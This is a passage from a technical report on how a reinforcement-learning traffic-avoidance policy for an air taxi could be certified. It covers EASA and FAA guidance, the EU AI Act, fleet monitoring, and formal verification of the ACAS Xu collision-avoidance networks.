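- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant breaks each property down into claims small enough to support with evidence. This suits a neural network because the evidence does not have to trace code to requirements. The rest of the software can still follow DO-178C.

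Luettig and colleagues tried to meet conventional software objectives on a much simpler problem than air traffic. Their networks identify coloured lights connected to an aircraft computer, a task they rated level A for emergency lighting. The first network misidentified every motor and empty socket, usually with complete confidence, so they added a second network to screen out unfamiliar devices. The second network still accepted a new type of green light that behaved electrically like a blue one. Their argument also had gaps, because they did not know whether their list of operating conditions was complete, how much test data was enough, or whether they had found every source of unintended behaviour.

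In the FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied the properties to a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to line up an aircraft with the runway centre after touchdown. They assumed level A and found the approach promising, but considered only networks trained on labelled examples and called for further work. The FAA and NASA are still considering the properties as a basis for an alternative means of compliance, so an applicant can't yet treat them as accepted.

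For the taxi policy, innocuity is probably the hardest of the three to show. The policy could turn needlessly towards an aircraft that would have passed safely. No requirement specifies such a turn, and engineers can't search the weights for the part that causes it. They would have to look for these turns in simulated traffic and agree with the authority on how many hours without one are enough.

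## Applying the guidance written for machine learning

The authorities recognize that conventional software objectives fit trained networks badly. EASA therefore asks for learning assurance, which is evidence that the data, the training and the trained model are sound. This evidence replaces tracing code to detailed requirements, but only for the network. The sensors, the displays and the software that runs the network must still meet the ordinary standards.

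*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the misfit to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. That description suits a network trained on labelled images, but the air taxi policy learned from simulated flights and has no labelled data set. The applicant therefore first has to work out what the guidance would apply to.

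### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from small tests to the complete system. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted this by adding a V for training, which makes a W. The first V ends with a verified model on the training computer, and the second ends with a verified copy on the aircraft computer.

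| Step | Network that finds aircraft in camera images | Taxi policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain (ODD) | Light, weather, distance, types of aircraft | Traffic, wind, sensor errors, aircraft performance, behaviour of other aircraft |
| Data | Labelled images | Scenarios, simulator and reward |
| Training | Adjust the weights to match the labels | Adjust the weights to raise the expected reward |
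| Verification of the model | Images not used in training | Encounters not used in training, simulated to the end |
| Implementation | Convert the network for the aircraft computer | The same, after removing the parts used only in training |
| Verification of the implementation | Repeat the image tests on the aircraft computer | Repeat whole encounters on the aircraft computer |

EASA's guidance for reinforcement learning is still only a proposal, so the last column shows what an applicant could offer, not what an authority has agreed to accept.

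### Requirements and the operational design domain

The process begins with what the network must do and the conditions in which it must do it. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the complete system from the ODD of the learned component. For the taxi policy, the ODD might include (all figures invented):

- up to four other aircraft within five kilometres
- closing speeds up to 150 metres per second
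- heights from 500 to 3,000 feet above the ground
- position errors up to 30 metres
- gusts up to 25 knots
- an available climb rate of at least 500 feet per minute
- other aircraft that carry the same policy, carry TCAS II or fly straight on

The last item has no counterpart in the ODD of a camera network. It belongs in this ODD because the policy learned its manoeuvres against aircraft that behaved in particular ways. If a competitor retrains its fleet and those aircraft behave differently, a taxi could leave its ODD even in clear weather with all its equipment working.

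The policy's own manoeuvres can also take the taxi outside the ODD. For example, a turn away from one aircraft may bring a fifth within five kilometres. The requirements must therefore state how the taxi detects that it has reached the boundary and what it does next.

According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA expects evidence across the entire ODD, including edge cases and corner cases. An edge case has a rare value of one parameter, and a corner case has rare values of several at once. Testing only the lowest and highest values of the six numerical parameters above would give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Running a thousand encounters for each would take 64,000 simulations, which is easy. With 20 parameters, there would be about a million combinations, and the same plan would take about a billion simulations. Even if the policy passed all of these tests, it could still fail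 at values between the extremes.

### Scenarios, simulator and reward in place of data

A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if situations occur in it about as often as they do in service. EASA describes a research project, MLEAP, that studied generalisation, robustness and how to show that a data set is complete and representative. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the project from May 2022 to May 2024.

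For the taxi policy, the scenarios determine where each simulated encounter starts, the simulator determines how it develops, and the reward scores the result. An applicant would have to put all three under configuration control, because a change to any of them can change the trained policy. Each reward term should also trace to a requirement, so that a reviewer can question the weight given to a minute's delay.

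Completeness and representativeness conflict here. Dangerous encounters are so rare that a realistic mixture would contain too few to learn from, so engineers deliberately add more, which can distort the policy. In the earlier example, the penalty was 1,000 points for an NMAC and 1 point for a turn. Suppose a certain ambiguous radar picture comes from a real conflict once in 10,000 times, and a turn always resolves the conflict (both assumptions are invented). Flying straight on then has an average penalty of 0.1 points, compared with 1 point for turning, so the best policy is to fly straight on.

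Now suppose the engineers make conflicts 100 times as common in training. Flying straight then loses about 10 points on average, and the best policy turns every time. In service, 9,999 out of 10,000 of those turns would be unnecessary. The engineers can correct for this by counting each added conflict at one-hundredth of its weight, but they have to know the correction is needed.

A labelled data set also stays the same while the network learns, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy's choices determine which situations it experiences. As the policy gets better at avoiding close encounters, it gets less practice at escaping from them. To make up for this, engineers can start some simulated flights in the middle of a close encounter, and they should record how many.

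EASA expects training, validation and test data to be independent of each other. Testing on new random scenarios from the generator used for training only partly meets this expectation. If the generator never produces a helicopter climbing out of a hospital landing site, neither the training nor the test scenarios will contain one. Recorded traffic or a separately built encounter model would be better test material.

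Some applicants may use a second network to search for difficult scenarios. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Engineers can check the scenarios the search finds but not those it misses, so the exemption would be hard to claim if the applicant relied on the search to show completeness.

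### Training

During training, the applicant records everything needed to repeat the run, including the algorithm, the network's structure, the software versions and the random starting points. For multi-agent training, the record also includes the policies of the other simulated aircraft at each stage of their learning.

Engineers usually train several policies from different random starting points and keep the one with the best test results. This makes the chosen policy look safer than it is. Suppose 20 policies all have an NMAC in one encounter per 1,000, and each flies 10,000 test encounters. They will average ten NMACs each, but the best of the 20 will typically have about five by luck. The applicant must therefore test the chosen policy again on encounters that were not used to choose it.

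Hazard analysis can guide the training. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding control actions that are unsafe in a given context, such as turning too late or returning to course too early. Engineers divide the task into subtasks, identify unsafe actions and the scenarios in which those actions lead to a loss, and change the training to prevent them. They repeat this until the remaining scenarios meet the safety criteria. *RL-STPA* demonstrates the method on a drone that navigates and lands, but not on traffic avoidance.

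The method gives the applicant a documented reason for each change to the training, which most published experiments lack. But it can only address scenarios that somebody has identified. After many rounds the policy may also have adapted to those scenarios, so passing them may no longer be good evidence of how it handles others.

### Verification of the model

This step checks whether the policy also works in encounters it was not trained on. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA wants quantifiable bounds on generalisation, verification of the requirements against a formal specification, and stable and robust behaviour throughout the ODD. Statistical testing alone can't provide all of this, so researchers have also turned to formal proof.

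The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance in training and its performance over the ODD:

generalisation gap = average loss over the ODD − average loss in training

Nobody can measure the first term exactly, so the applicant estimates it from new encounters and states an upper limit with a level of confidence. The usual formulas assume independent samples. Well-separated images can count as independent when testing a camera network, but successive decisions in one encounter are not independent. If a policy makes one decision per second and each encounter lasts three minutes, 10,000 encounters contain 1.8 million decisions but only 10,000 independent trials. Counting each decision as a trial would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

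Stability needs a special definition too. EASA's general aim is that a small change in the input should not cause a large change in the output, but collision avoidance sometimes requires a large change. Near the boundary between passing in front of another aircraft and passing behind it, a shift of one metre can reverse the best manoeuvre, and a compromise between the two might be the worst choice. A workable requirement would allow the reversal at the boundary but forbid the policy from switching back and forth once it has chosen.

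### Implementation and the return to requirements

The aircraft carries a converted copy of the network, which EASA calls the inference model. The conversion drops the critic, since only training uses it, and may reduce the precision of the weights. Storing each of the 20,485 numbers in one byte instead of four would cut the file from 82 to about 20 kilobytes. A byte can hold only 256 different values, so weights between −2 and 2 would be rounded to values about 0.016 apart.

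For a camera network, engineers can compare the two versions image by image. A policy needs a stricter comparison because each manoeuvre changes what the aircraft observes next. Suppose the versions disagree on one decision in 1,000, independently each time. Over 60 decisions, the chance of at least one disagreement is:

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058

Nearly 6% of encounters would then develop differently. Most of the differences may be harmless, but to find out, the applicant has to run the encounters to the end, preferably on the aircraft computer with real sensor delays.

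The W-shaped process ends with an independent check of the data and learning process, followed by verification of the requirements for the network and the wider system. For the air taxi, the independent reviewers would check how the engineers chose the scenarios and reward, and whether any test encounters had leaked into training. This review is probably the most useful part of learning assurance for a policy like this. It does not supply a correct manoeuvre for each encounter, so most of the final evidence is still about outcomes.

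### EASA's levels and the taxi policy

EASA sorts AI applications by how they divide authority between human and machine. At Level 1, the system assists a person, either with information (1A) or with a decision (1B). At Level 2, it decides and acts under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B). At Level 3, called advanced automation, people intervene little or not at all in real time. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposed rules, describes 3A as automation a human can override and 3B as automation a human cannot override.

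| Version of the taxi policy | Likely level |
|---|---|
| Advises a pilot on board, who decides | 1B |
| Recommends a manoeuvre to a remote pilot, who decides | 1B |
| Flies the manoeuvre while a pilot oversees that one taxi | 2 |
| Flies the manoeuvre while a remote crew supervises many taxis and can override it | 3A |
| Flies the manoeuvre and nobody can override it | 3B |
| Proposes a new route from the ground to a dispatcher, who decides | 1B |

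The level measures the system's authority. EASA treats safety impact as a separate criterion, so a collision-avoidance advisory can be Level 1B and still need strict assurance. The levels can also differ little in practice. If a remote crew supervises ten taxis and has 20 seconds to react, the override that makes the design 3A may never be used. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

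The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would allow nothing above Level 1. Halldale quotes its view that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The point about reasoning is a serious objection to a learned policy. The demand that only humans decide is harder to apply to collision avoidance, where airline crews already follow advisories immediately.

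### What each text covers

As of early December 2026, none of the main texts on machine learning had become a binding rule that an applicant could use to certify the taxi policy.

| Text | Status | Learning methods | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Published guidance, not binding | Machine learning, with reinforcement learning left for later | 1 and 2 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed specifications | Supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
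| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance, consultation closed | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds 3 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Industry standard, due at the end of 2026 | Drafts address supervised learning | No approval levels of its own |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance (July 2024) | Statement of strategy, not requirements | Separates systems that stop learning from those that continue | Does not use EASA's levels |

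Supervised learning uses examples with correct answers, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in examples without them. Reinforcement learning belongs to neither group.

EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But the agency may refer to it in a certification review item, so a particular applicant may have to show that it meets objectives from the paper even though they are not generally binding. The paper's worked examples include visual landing guidance, radio frequency suggestions for pilots and automatic taxiing on the ground, but none is a policy for avoiding traffic in flight.

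NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, which EASA normally uses to consult on new rules. It would create general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA intends to extend later to reinforcement learning, according to Unmanned Airspace. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work list rules on VTOL aircraft and U-space among those it may amend.

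The proposal also limits how dangerous a failure may be. EASA told Halldale that it would initially cap the criticality of AI systems. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone-rules website 120magl, reports that the specifications exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and those that keep learning in operation. It also lists assurance levels from AL2 to AL6, and the absence of an AL1 is consistent with such a limit.

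The pilotless taxi would therefore fall outside the proposal for three reasons: it uses reinforcement learning, operates at Level 3 and has a catastrophic failure condition. A piloted taxi with an advisory policy could avoid the last two, but it would still use reinforcement learning.

An applicant might try to get around that by training a second network to imitate the first, using its manoeuvres as labels. Training the second network would formally count as supervised learning. This would make the network's conversion and testing easier to document, but the labels would be no better than the policy that produced them. An authority would probably ask for evidence about both networks.

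EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 to close these gaps in its technical guidance. The draft adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent, as in a pilotless taxi. Comments closed on 12 August. The agency plans a consolidation phase before it continues work on its AI strategy, so an applicant can use the draft to prepare for discussions with EASA but can't yet rely on its wording.

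The SAE and EUROCAE standard matters on both sides of the Atlantic because a joint working group is writing it. In June 2026, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) listed its publication for the end of the year. The drafts cover supervised learning and models that do not change after training, so the first edition will probably not cover the taxi policy. Even for a network that the standard covers, an authority would have to accept the standard as a means of compliance.

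### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends Regulation 2018/1139, the basic EU law on aviation safety. The amendment requires the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under certain articles on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. A safety component is one that protects people or whose failure endangers them, which includes an avoidance policy.

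The taxi manufacturer would therefore meet the AI Act's requirements as adapted in aviation rules, without seeking a separate AI Act approval before going to EASA. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to adapt those requirements, but until its specifications are final, there is little detail on how to meet them this way.

Human oversight is likely to cause the most difficulty. The Act calls for people to be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and a Level 3B taxi by definition gives them no override. The phrase "take into account" leaves rule-makers some room, for example to accept an independent monitor combined with fleet-wide supervision, but nobody has settled how much room they have.

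The law is also changing. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) marks up amendments that the Commission published in November 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text that member states' representatives confirmed in May would amend both the AI Act and Regulation 2018/1139.

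### The American approach and approvals so far

EASA writes general guidance first and expects applications to follow it. The FAA works mainly from individual applications and settles the difficult questions in issue papers. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours small steps, starting with low-risk uses, and treats a model that is fixed after training very differently from one that keeps learning in service. The taxi policy is fixed after training, so it is easier to certify in that respect.

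Under the American approach, an applicant can start work before a general rule on reinforcement learning exists, but the agreed criteria normally stay confidential. In Europe, an applicant can read the likely objectives in advance but may have to wait for the rules to cover its technology. A company that wants approval in both places would benefit from showing both authorities the same evidence before it commits to a simulator and reward function that one of them will not accept.

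Neither authority appears to have approved an airborne function that runs on a trained neural network. In the undated report *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European applications within 12 months, starting with runway-overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection. EASA does not appear to have announced approval of either. In its September 2026 paper, the agency still described AI in aircraft design as something the industry was exploring. The issue paper for Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser settled how to show compliance, which comes before approval.

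Approvals at higher levels are expected much later. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and 3B approvals in 2050. These dates are second-hand, and EASA has since drafted guidance for all three levels. The dates still suggest that a company should not base a business plan for this decade on a pilotless taxi with a learned policy.

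### Credit for a net safety benefit

A policy may prevent more accidents than it causes and still fail a conventional safety assessment. Suppose piloted taxis without the policy have 10⁻⁶ collisions per flight hour. With its advice, pilots avoid 60% of these, but needless turns cause new collisions at a rate of 10⁻⁷ (all figures invented):

collision rate = 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

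The policy halves the risk of collision, so at 200,000 flight hours a year, one collision is expected every ten years instead of every five. But the needless turns are a catastrophic failure condition, and their rate is 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. An authority that applied the limit strictly would reject the policy and leave passengers with the greater risk.

This is a good argument for giving some credit to systems that add protection to an already approved aircraft. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but it insists in the same paper that AI cannot lower safety expectations. It gives no method for weighing that benefit against those expectations.

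The argument depends on what the policy is compared with, and this makes it weak for the pilotless taxi. Without any avoidance system, the taxi would have far more collisions, so almost any policy would show a large benefit over that baseline. But no authority would approve such a taxi. A fairer comparison is with a piloted taxi or with standard avoidance equipment, and the policy might not show a benefit there.

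Engineers can estimate the prevented collisions from known encounters, but the new ones are less certain because they may come from situations that nobody thought to simulate. If the operator uses the lower risk to justify flying more taxis in the same airspace, part of the benefit disappears.

### Shadow operation

An applicant could gather evidence from real flights before giving the policy any authority. In shadow operation, the policy runs on board a piloted air taxi, which records the policy's choices but doesn't show them to the pilot or act on them.

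This would reveal needless manoeuvres quickly. At the hypothetical rate used earlier of one per 100 flight hours, the fleet would record 2,000 in a year. Real conflicts would be much rarer. At one potential NMAC per 10,000 hours, the fleet would encounter only 20 in that time, too few to show a very low risk ratio.

The recordings also have a limit that does not affect a camera network. If the policy would have turned left and the pilot turned right, everything afterwards results from the pilot's choice. Engineers can't tell from the recording whether the left turn would have worked, so they have to simulate the rest of the encounter from the point of disagreement. Shadow operation is therefore better for finding errors in the sensor data and the scenario mixture than for proving that the policy's manoeuvres are safe.

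### Retraining as a design change

The weights stay frozen after approval. EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not permit learning during operations in certified environments. Engineers may retrain the model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

US and European rules both divide changes to an approved design into minor and major ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. New weights for a level A avoidance function would almost certainly be a major change, even if the applicant added only a few training scenarios.

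With conventional software, engineers can often show that a correction affects one part of the program and repeat only the tests that depend on it. Retraining can alter all 20,485 numbers, so the applicant has no unchanged part to exclude from retesting. Suppose the original policy fails in 100 of 100,000 test encounters and the retrained one in 60. Retraining may have fixed 60 of the old failures and added 20 new ones. The failure rate has fallen, but the authority would want to know about the 20 new failures, especially if encounters like those are common over a particular city.

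The operator then has to decide how to introduce the new version. If it updates half the fleet first, a flaw in the new weights affects only 30 taxis. But in 900 of the 1,770 possible pairs of taxis, or 51%, one taxi then runs the old policy and the other runs the new one. The applicant has to test that combination as well, although it will be in use for only a few weeks.

Restricting operations is often a quicker response to a flaw than retraining. If the policy works badly with five aircraft close together, the operator can reduce the number of departures or close a landing site during storms. Because the weights stay the same, the earlier evidence remains valid, provided the restriction keeps the aircraft out of that situation.

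### Monitoring the fleet for drift

The conditions in which a policy operates can change after its weights are frozen. A new landing site may require steeper approaches, delivery drones may become more common, ageing batteries may reduce the available climb rate, and a competitor may retrain its fleet. Engineers call such changes drift when they gradually make operating conditions differ from those in training.

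The proposed European framework would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Collisions are too rare to be a useful indicator, and NMACs are little better. If the policy has a risk ratio of 0.01 and the taxis have one potential NMAC per 10,000 flight hours, the fleet should have one actual NMAC in five years. Even if the policy became ten times worse, the operator would see only two a year.

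Counting more common events gives earlier warning. Suppose the fleet normally loses well clear once per 500 flight hours (an invented rate), or about 31 times in four weeks. If the rate rises by half, the expected count is 46. Random variation alone would rarely produce that many, so the operator could notice the change within about a month. The operator could also count needless manoeuvres, reversals from climb to descent, pilot overrides and time spent outside the ODD.

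The operator can also compare the inputs with those in training. The comparison has to include combinations of parameters, not just each parameter separately. Four neighbours and a closing speed of 150 metres per second may each be normal, but the training scenarios might never have combined them. The comparison should also cover harmless encounters, since drift may show there first.

The indicators need thresholds agreed with the authority beforehand, because grounding all 60 taxis will be expensive. On piloted taxis, the pilots also have a stake in how the recordings are used. The European Cockpit Association wants operators to use pilot-generated data only with the pilots' collective consent, and never to punish them. If an operator ignored this, pilots might be less willing to override the policy or report why they did so, and overrides are among the clearest signs that a policy no longer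 suits its traffic.

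## Proving properties of the trained network

Formal proof can find some flaws before the first flight, whereas monitoring a fleet reveals a flaw only after a taxi has met the situation that triggers it. Engineers state a property, such as "if another aircraft is straight ahead and closing, the network orders a turn". A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a given range, or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. Much of the research on proof for collision avoidance has used one set of networks trained to reproduce the table in ACAS Xu, the avoidance system for large drones.

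### The 45 ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu table for horizontal manoeuvres took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it to about two gigabytes, with scores for 120 million situations, but that was still too large for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a single network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes. Running the network took 50 times as long as looking up the table, which was too slow for a system that may have to assess 30 intruders every second.

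They therefore divided the table by the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) and by the previous advisory (five values), and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network runs in any situation, so using the networks is slightly faster than using the table.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for a weak or strong turn to either side and for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.

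In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, slightly lower than the table's 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. Julian and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to the network's smooth scores between the table's points.

### How a verifier proves a property

These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. If a verifier can determine which line applies to every unit, the whole network becomes one linear formula, whose lowest value over a range is easy to find.

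A tiny invented network shows how this works. Its only input, x, is the distance to an intruder in kilometres. It has two ReLUs, a and b, and one output, y:

a = max(0, 3 − x)

b = max(0, 2 − x)

y = 2a − 3b − 0.5

The aircraft turns if y is above zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that it always turns when the intruder is between 1 and 2.5 kilometres away. In that range 3 − x is always positive, so a equals 3 − x and needs no split. The other unit changes at 2 kilometres, which leaves two cases:

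- From 1 to 2 kilometres, y = 2(3 − x) − 3(2 − x) − 0.5 = x − 0.5. The lowest value is 0.5, at 1 kilometre.
- From 2 to 2.5 kilometres, y = 2(3 − x) − 0.5 = 5.5 − 2x. The lowest value is 0.5, at 2.5 kilometres.

Both values are above zero, so the property holds at every distance in the range, including those that nobody tested.

If the engineers extend the range down to zero, y is still x − 0.5 in the case below 2 kilometres, so it is negative when x is less than 0.5. The verifier might return x = 0.25 as a counterexample. At that distance, a is 2.75, b is 1.75 and y is −0.25, so the aircraft flies straight on with the intruder 250 metres away. Tests at 1 and 2 kilometres would not have found this error.

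A network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers avoid most of them by replacing a ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. Between 1 and 2.5 kilometres, b never exceeds (2.5 − x) ÷ 1.5. Substituting this into the formula for y gives:

y ≥ 2(3 − x) − 2(2.5 − x) − 0.5 = 0.5

This proves the original property without any split. If the bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds, the verifier uses a method called branch and bound, in which it divides the range or splits a ReLU and tries again.

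### From Reluplex to the 2026 verifiers

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the verifier of the same name, which made the ACAS Xu networks a standard test. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, and splits a ReLU only after simpler corrections have failed several times. The table gives six of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked.

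| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays within a limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: the network orders a turn | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
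| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Out of time | Not given |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advisory, so the property itself was wrong. The last counterexample in the table was a real error, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to copy.

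Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and although they could keep the rounding errors small, they could not guarantee that the errors never changed a result.

Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a competition that included 186 checks of the ACAS Xu networks, each limited to 116 seconds. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Proof is also becoming an ordinary engineering tool. For instance, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for users of its commercial software.

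The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, nearly 7,000 times as many as the invented taxi policy, but the checks on it covered small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. A proof about traffic has to cover a wide range of positions and speeds. The competition's closest equivalent is a set of nine control tasks in which a safety property must hold everywhere in a bounded range. Those tasks have two to six state variables, whereas the taxi policy has 25 inputs. The range of traffic that a useful property would have to cover is therefore a bigger obstacle than the policy's 256 ReLUs.

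Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. An applicant who relied on a proof would therefore have to qualify the verifier or check the proof independently. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

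A yes-or-no answer can also be too crude. If the taxi policy breaks a rule only in a tiny part of its input range, an authority will want to know how often a taxi would encounter those inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a property. A branch-and-bound method tested for comparison ran out of time on every ACAS Xu case. Probability bounds suit a numerical safety target well, but they depend on the assumed distribution of encounters.

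### Checking a network trained by reinforcement

The 45 networks learned from a table of correct answers. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev checked a network that is much closer to the taxi policy, because it learned to avoid traffic through reinforcement learning. The network has two layers of 64 units and steers an aircraft around a single intruder. It had already flown in a controlled test with two real airplanes. Cofer (2023) summarises the results in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

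The network was supposed to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 metres apart. The team used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to check whether the network, starting at exactly that distance, could let the aircraft get closer in the next second when another permitted turn would have prevented it. Marabou found such a case at every intruder angle they sampled and, in Cofer's words, the aircraft "does not turn away from incoming intruder".

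They also wrote down the manoeuvre they expected in six common encounters, including a head-on approach, and the network failed to meet five of the six expectations. It met the other by always turning away from an intruder flying alongside in the same direction, less than 2,750 metres away. At one of five test points, an input error of 2% of the normalised scale was enough to switch the network's output from a strong left turn to a right turn.

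The likely cause is that training flights seldom reached the 2,000-metre boundary. Engineers can help correct this by starting new training flights from the counterexamples. After retraining, they would have to repeat every proof.

A counterexample may also describe an impossible situation. Some of this network's inputs are related by a sine function, which Marabou couldn't represent, so the team had to fix one angle in each check. The taxi policy's 25 inputs would have many such dependencies. Unless the engineers specify them, the verifier could report a failure for a combination of positions and speeds that never occurs.

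Cofer nevertheless considers small networks the best place to start, and suggests that proof could help support them up to level A if they have a few well-defined numerical inputs. The taxi policy uses numbers instead of images, but it has 25 inputs describing interacting aircraft, so its operating domain is not simple.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of these proofs concerns a single decision. Proving that the network turns when an intruder is straight ahead doesn't prove that it turns early enough, or that it won't reverse the turn two seconds later. To prove that an encounter stays safe, a verifier has to follow a loop in which the network chooses a command, the aircraft moves, the inputs change and the network chooses again. Researchers call this closed-loop verification.

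Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the loop backwards. They started from every state in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation. For each one, they worked out where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, given what the networks would have commanded there, and repeated this step. If these steps led back beyond the system's range of about 10 nautical miles, they had found an encounter that begins safely and ends in an NMAC.

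To make this feasible, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. The number of possible inputs is then finite, so a computer can run the network on each one. This works for any size or type of network, but the proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. An applicant would have to build the rounding into the aircraft's system and accept slightly worse performance.

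Their assumptions were generous. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every command at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

| Own speed (metres per second) | Intruder speed (metres per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 366 | 0 to 366 | NMACs found, usually within a minute |
| 305 to 366 | 0 to 366 | Proved safe with rounded inputs, in 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases |
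| 290 to 305 | 0 to 366 | NMAC found at 294 |
| 61 | 56 | Proved safe with rounded inputs, in 61 seconds and 38,400 cases |

Bak and Tran replayed the encounters that had ended in NMACs, this time using the original networks without rounding, and the networks still failed to prevent the NMACs. In one encounter, a faster intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving out of its path. The network then turned the drone back into that path.

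The last row of the table is encouraging for an air taxi that cruises at 60 metres per second, but it covers only one pair of speeds. Most of the failures in random simulations involved a slow drone and an intruder at around 300 metres per second, much faster than normal traffic over a city. But the backward search also found an NMAC with an intruder at 119 metres per second (231 knots), a realistic speed for an airplane near an airport.

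Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. When the two aircraft were at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 NMACs on average. When their height difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one NMAC in 21 million encounters.

### Sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders

A closed-loop proof is much harder without the generous assumptions. With perfect sensors, each situation leads to one command. If position errors leave two commands possible every second, a single starting position can lead to 2³⁰, or about a billion, command sequences over 30 seconds.

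Verifiers group nearby positions into sets instead of following each sequence separately. The sets grow with every step and begin to include positions that no real flight would reach, so the verifier may report a collision that can't happen. Smaller sets reduce these false alarms but take longer to check. Bak and Tran describe an earlier method that can allow for sensor error, imprecise turns and pilot delay in a simplified horizontal system. That analysis took 227 hours of processor time, even with both aircraft at fixed speeds and half as many units in each network layer.

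Other researchers have limited the starting positions instead. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) reports proofs for the five ACAS Xu networks used when both aircraft are at the same height, including switching between them. The proofs allow for uncertainty about where the aircraft start, and every scenario was safe. But safety in the chosen scenarios is little evidence of safety in others, and uncertainty about the starting position is a milder problem than a sensor that may be wrong every second.

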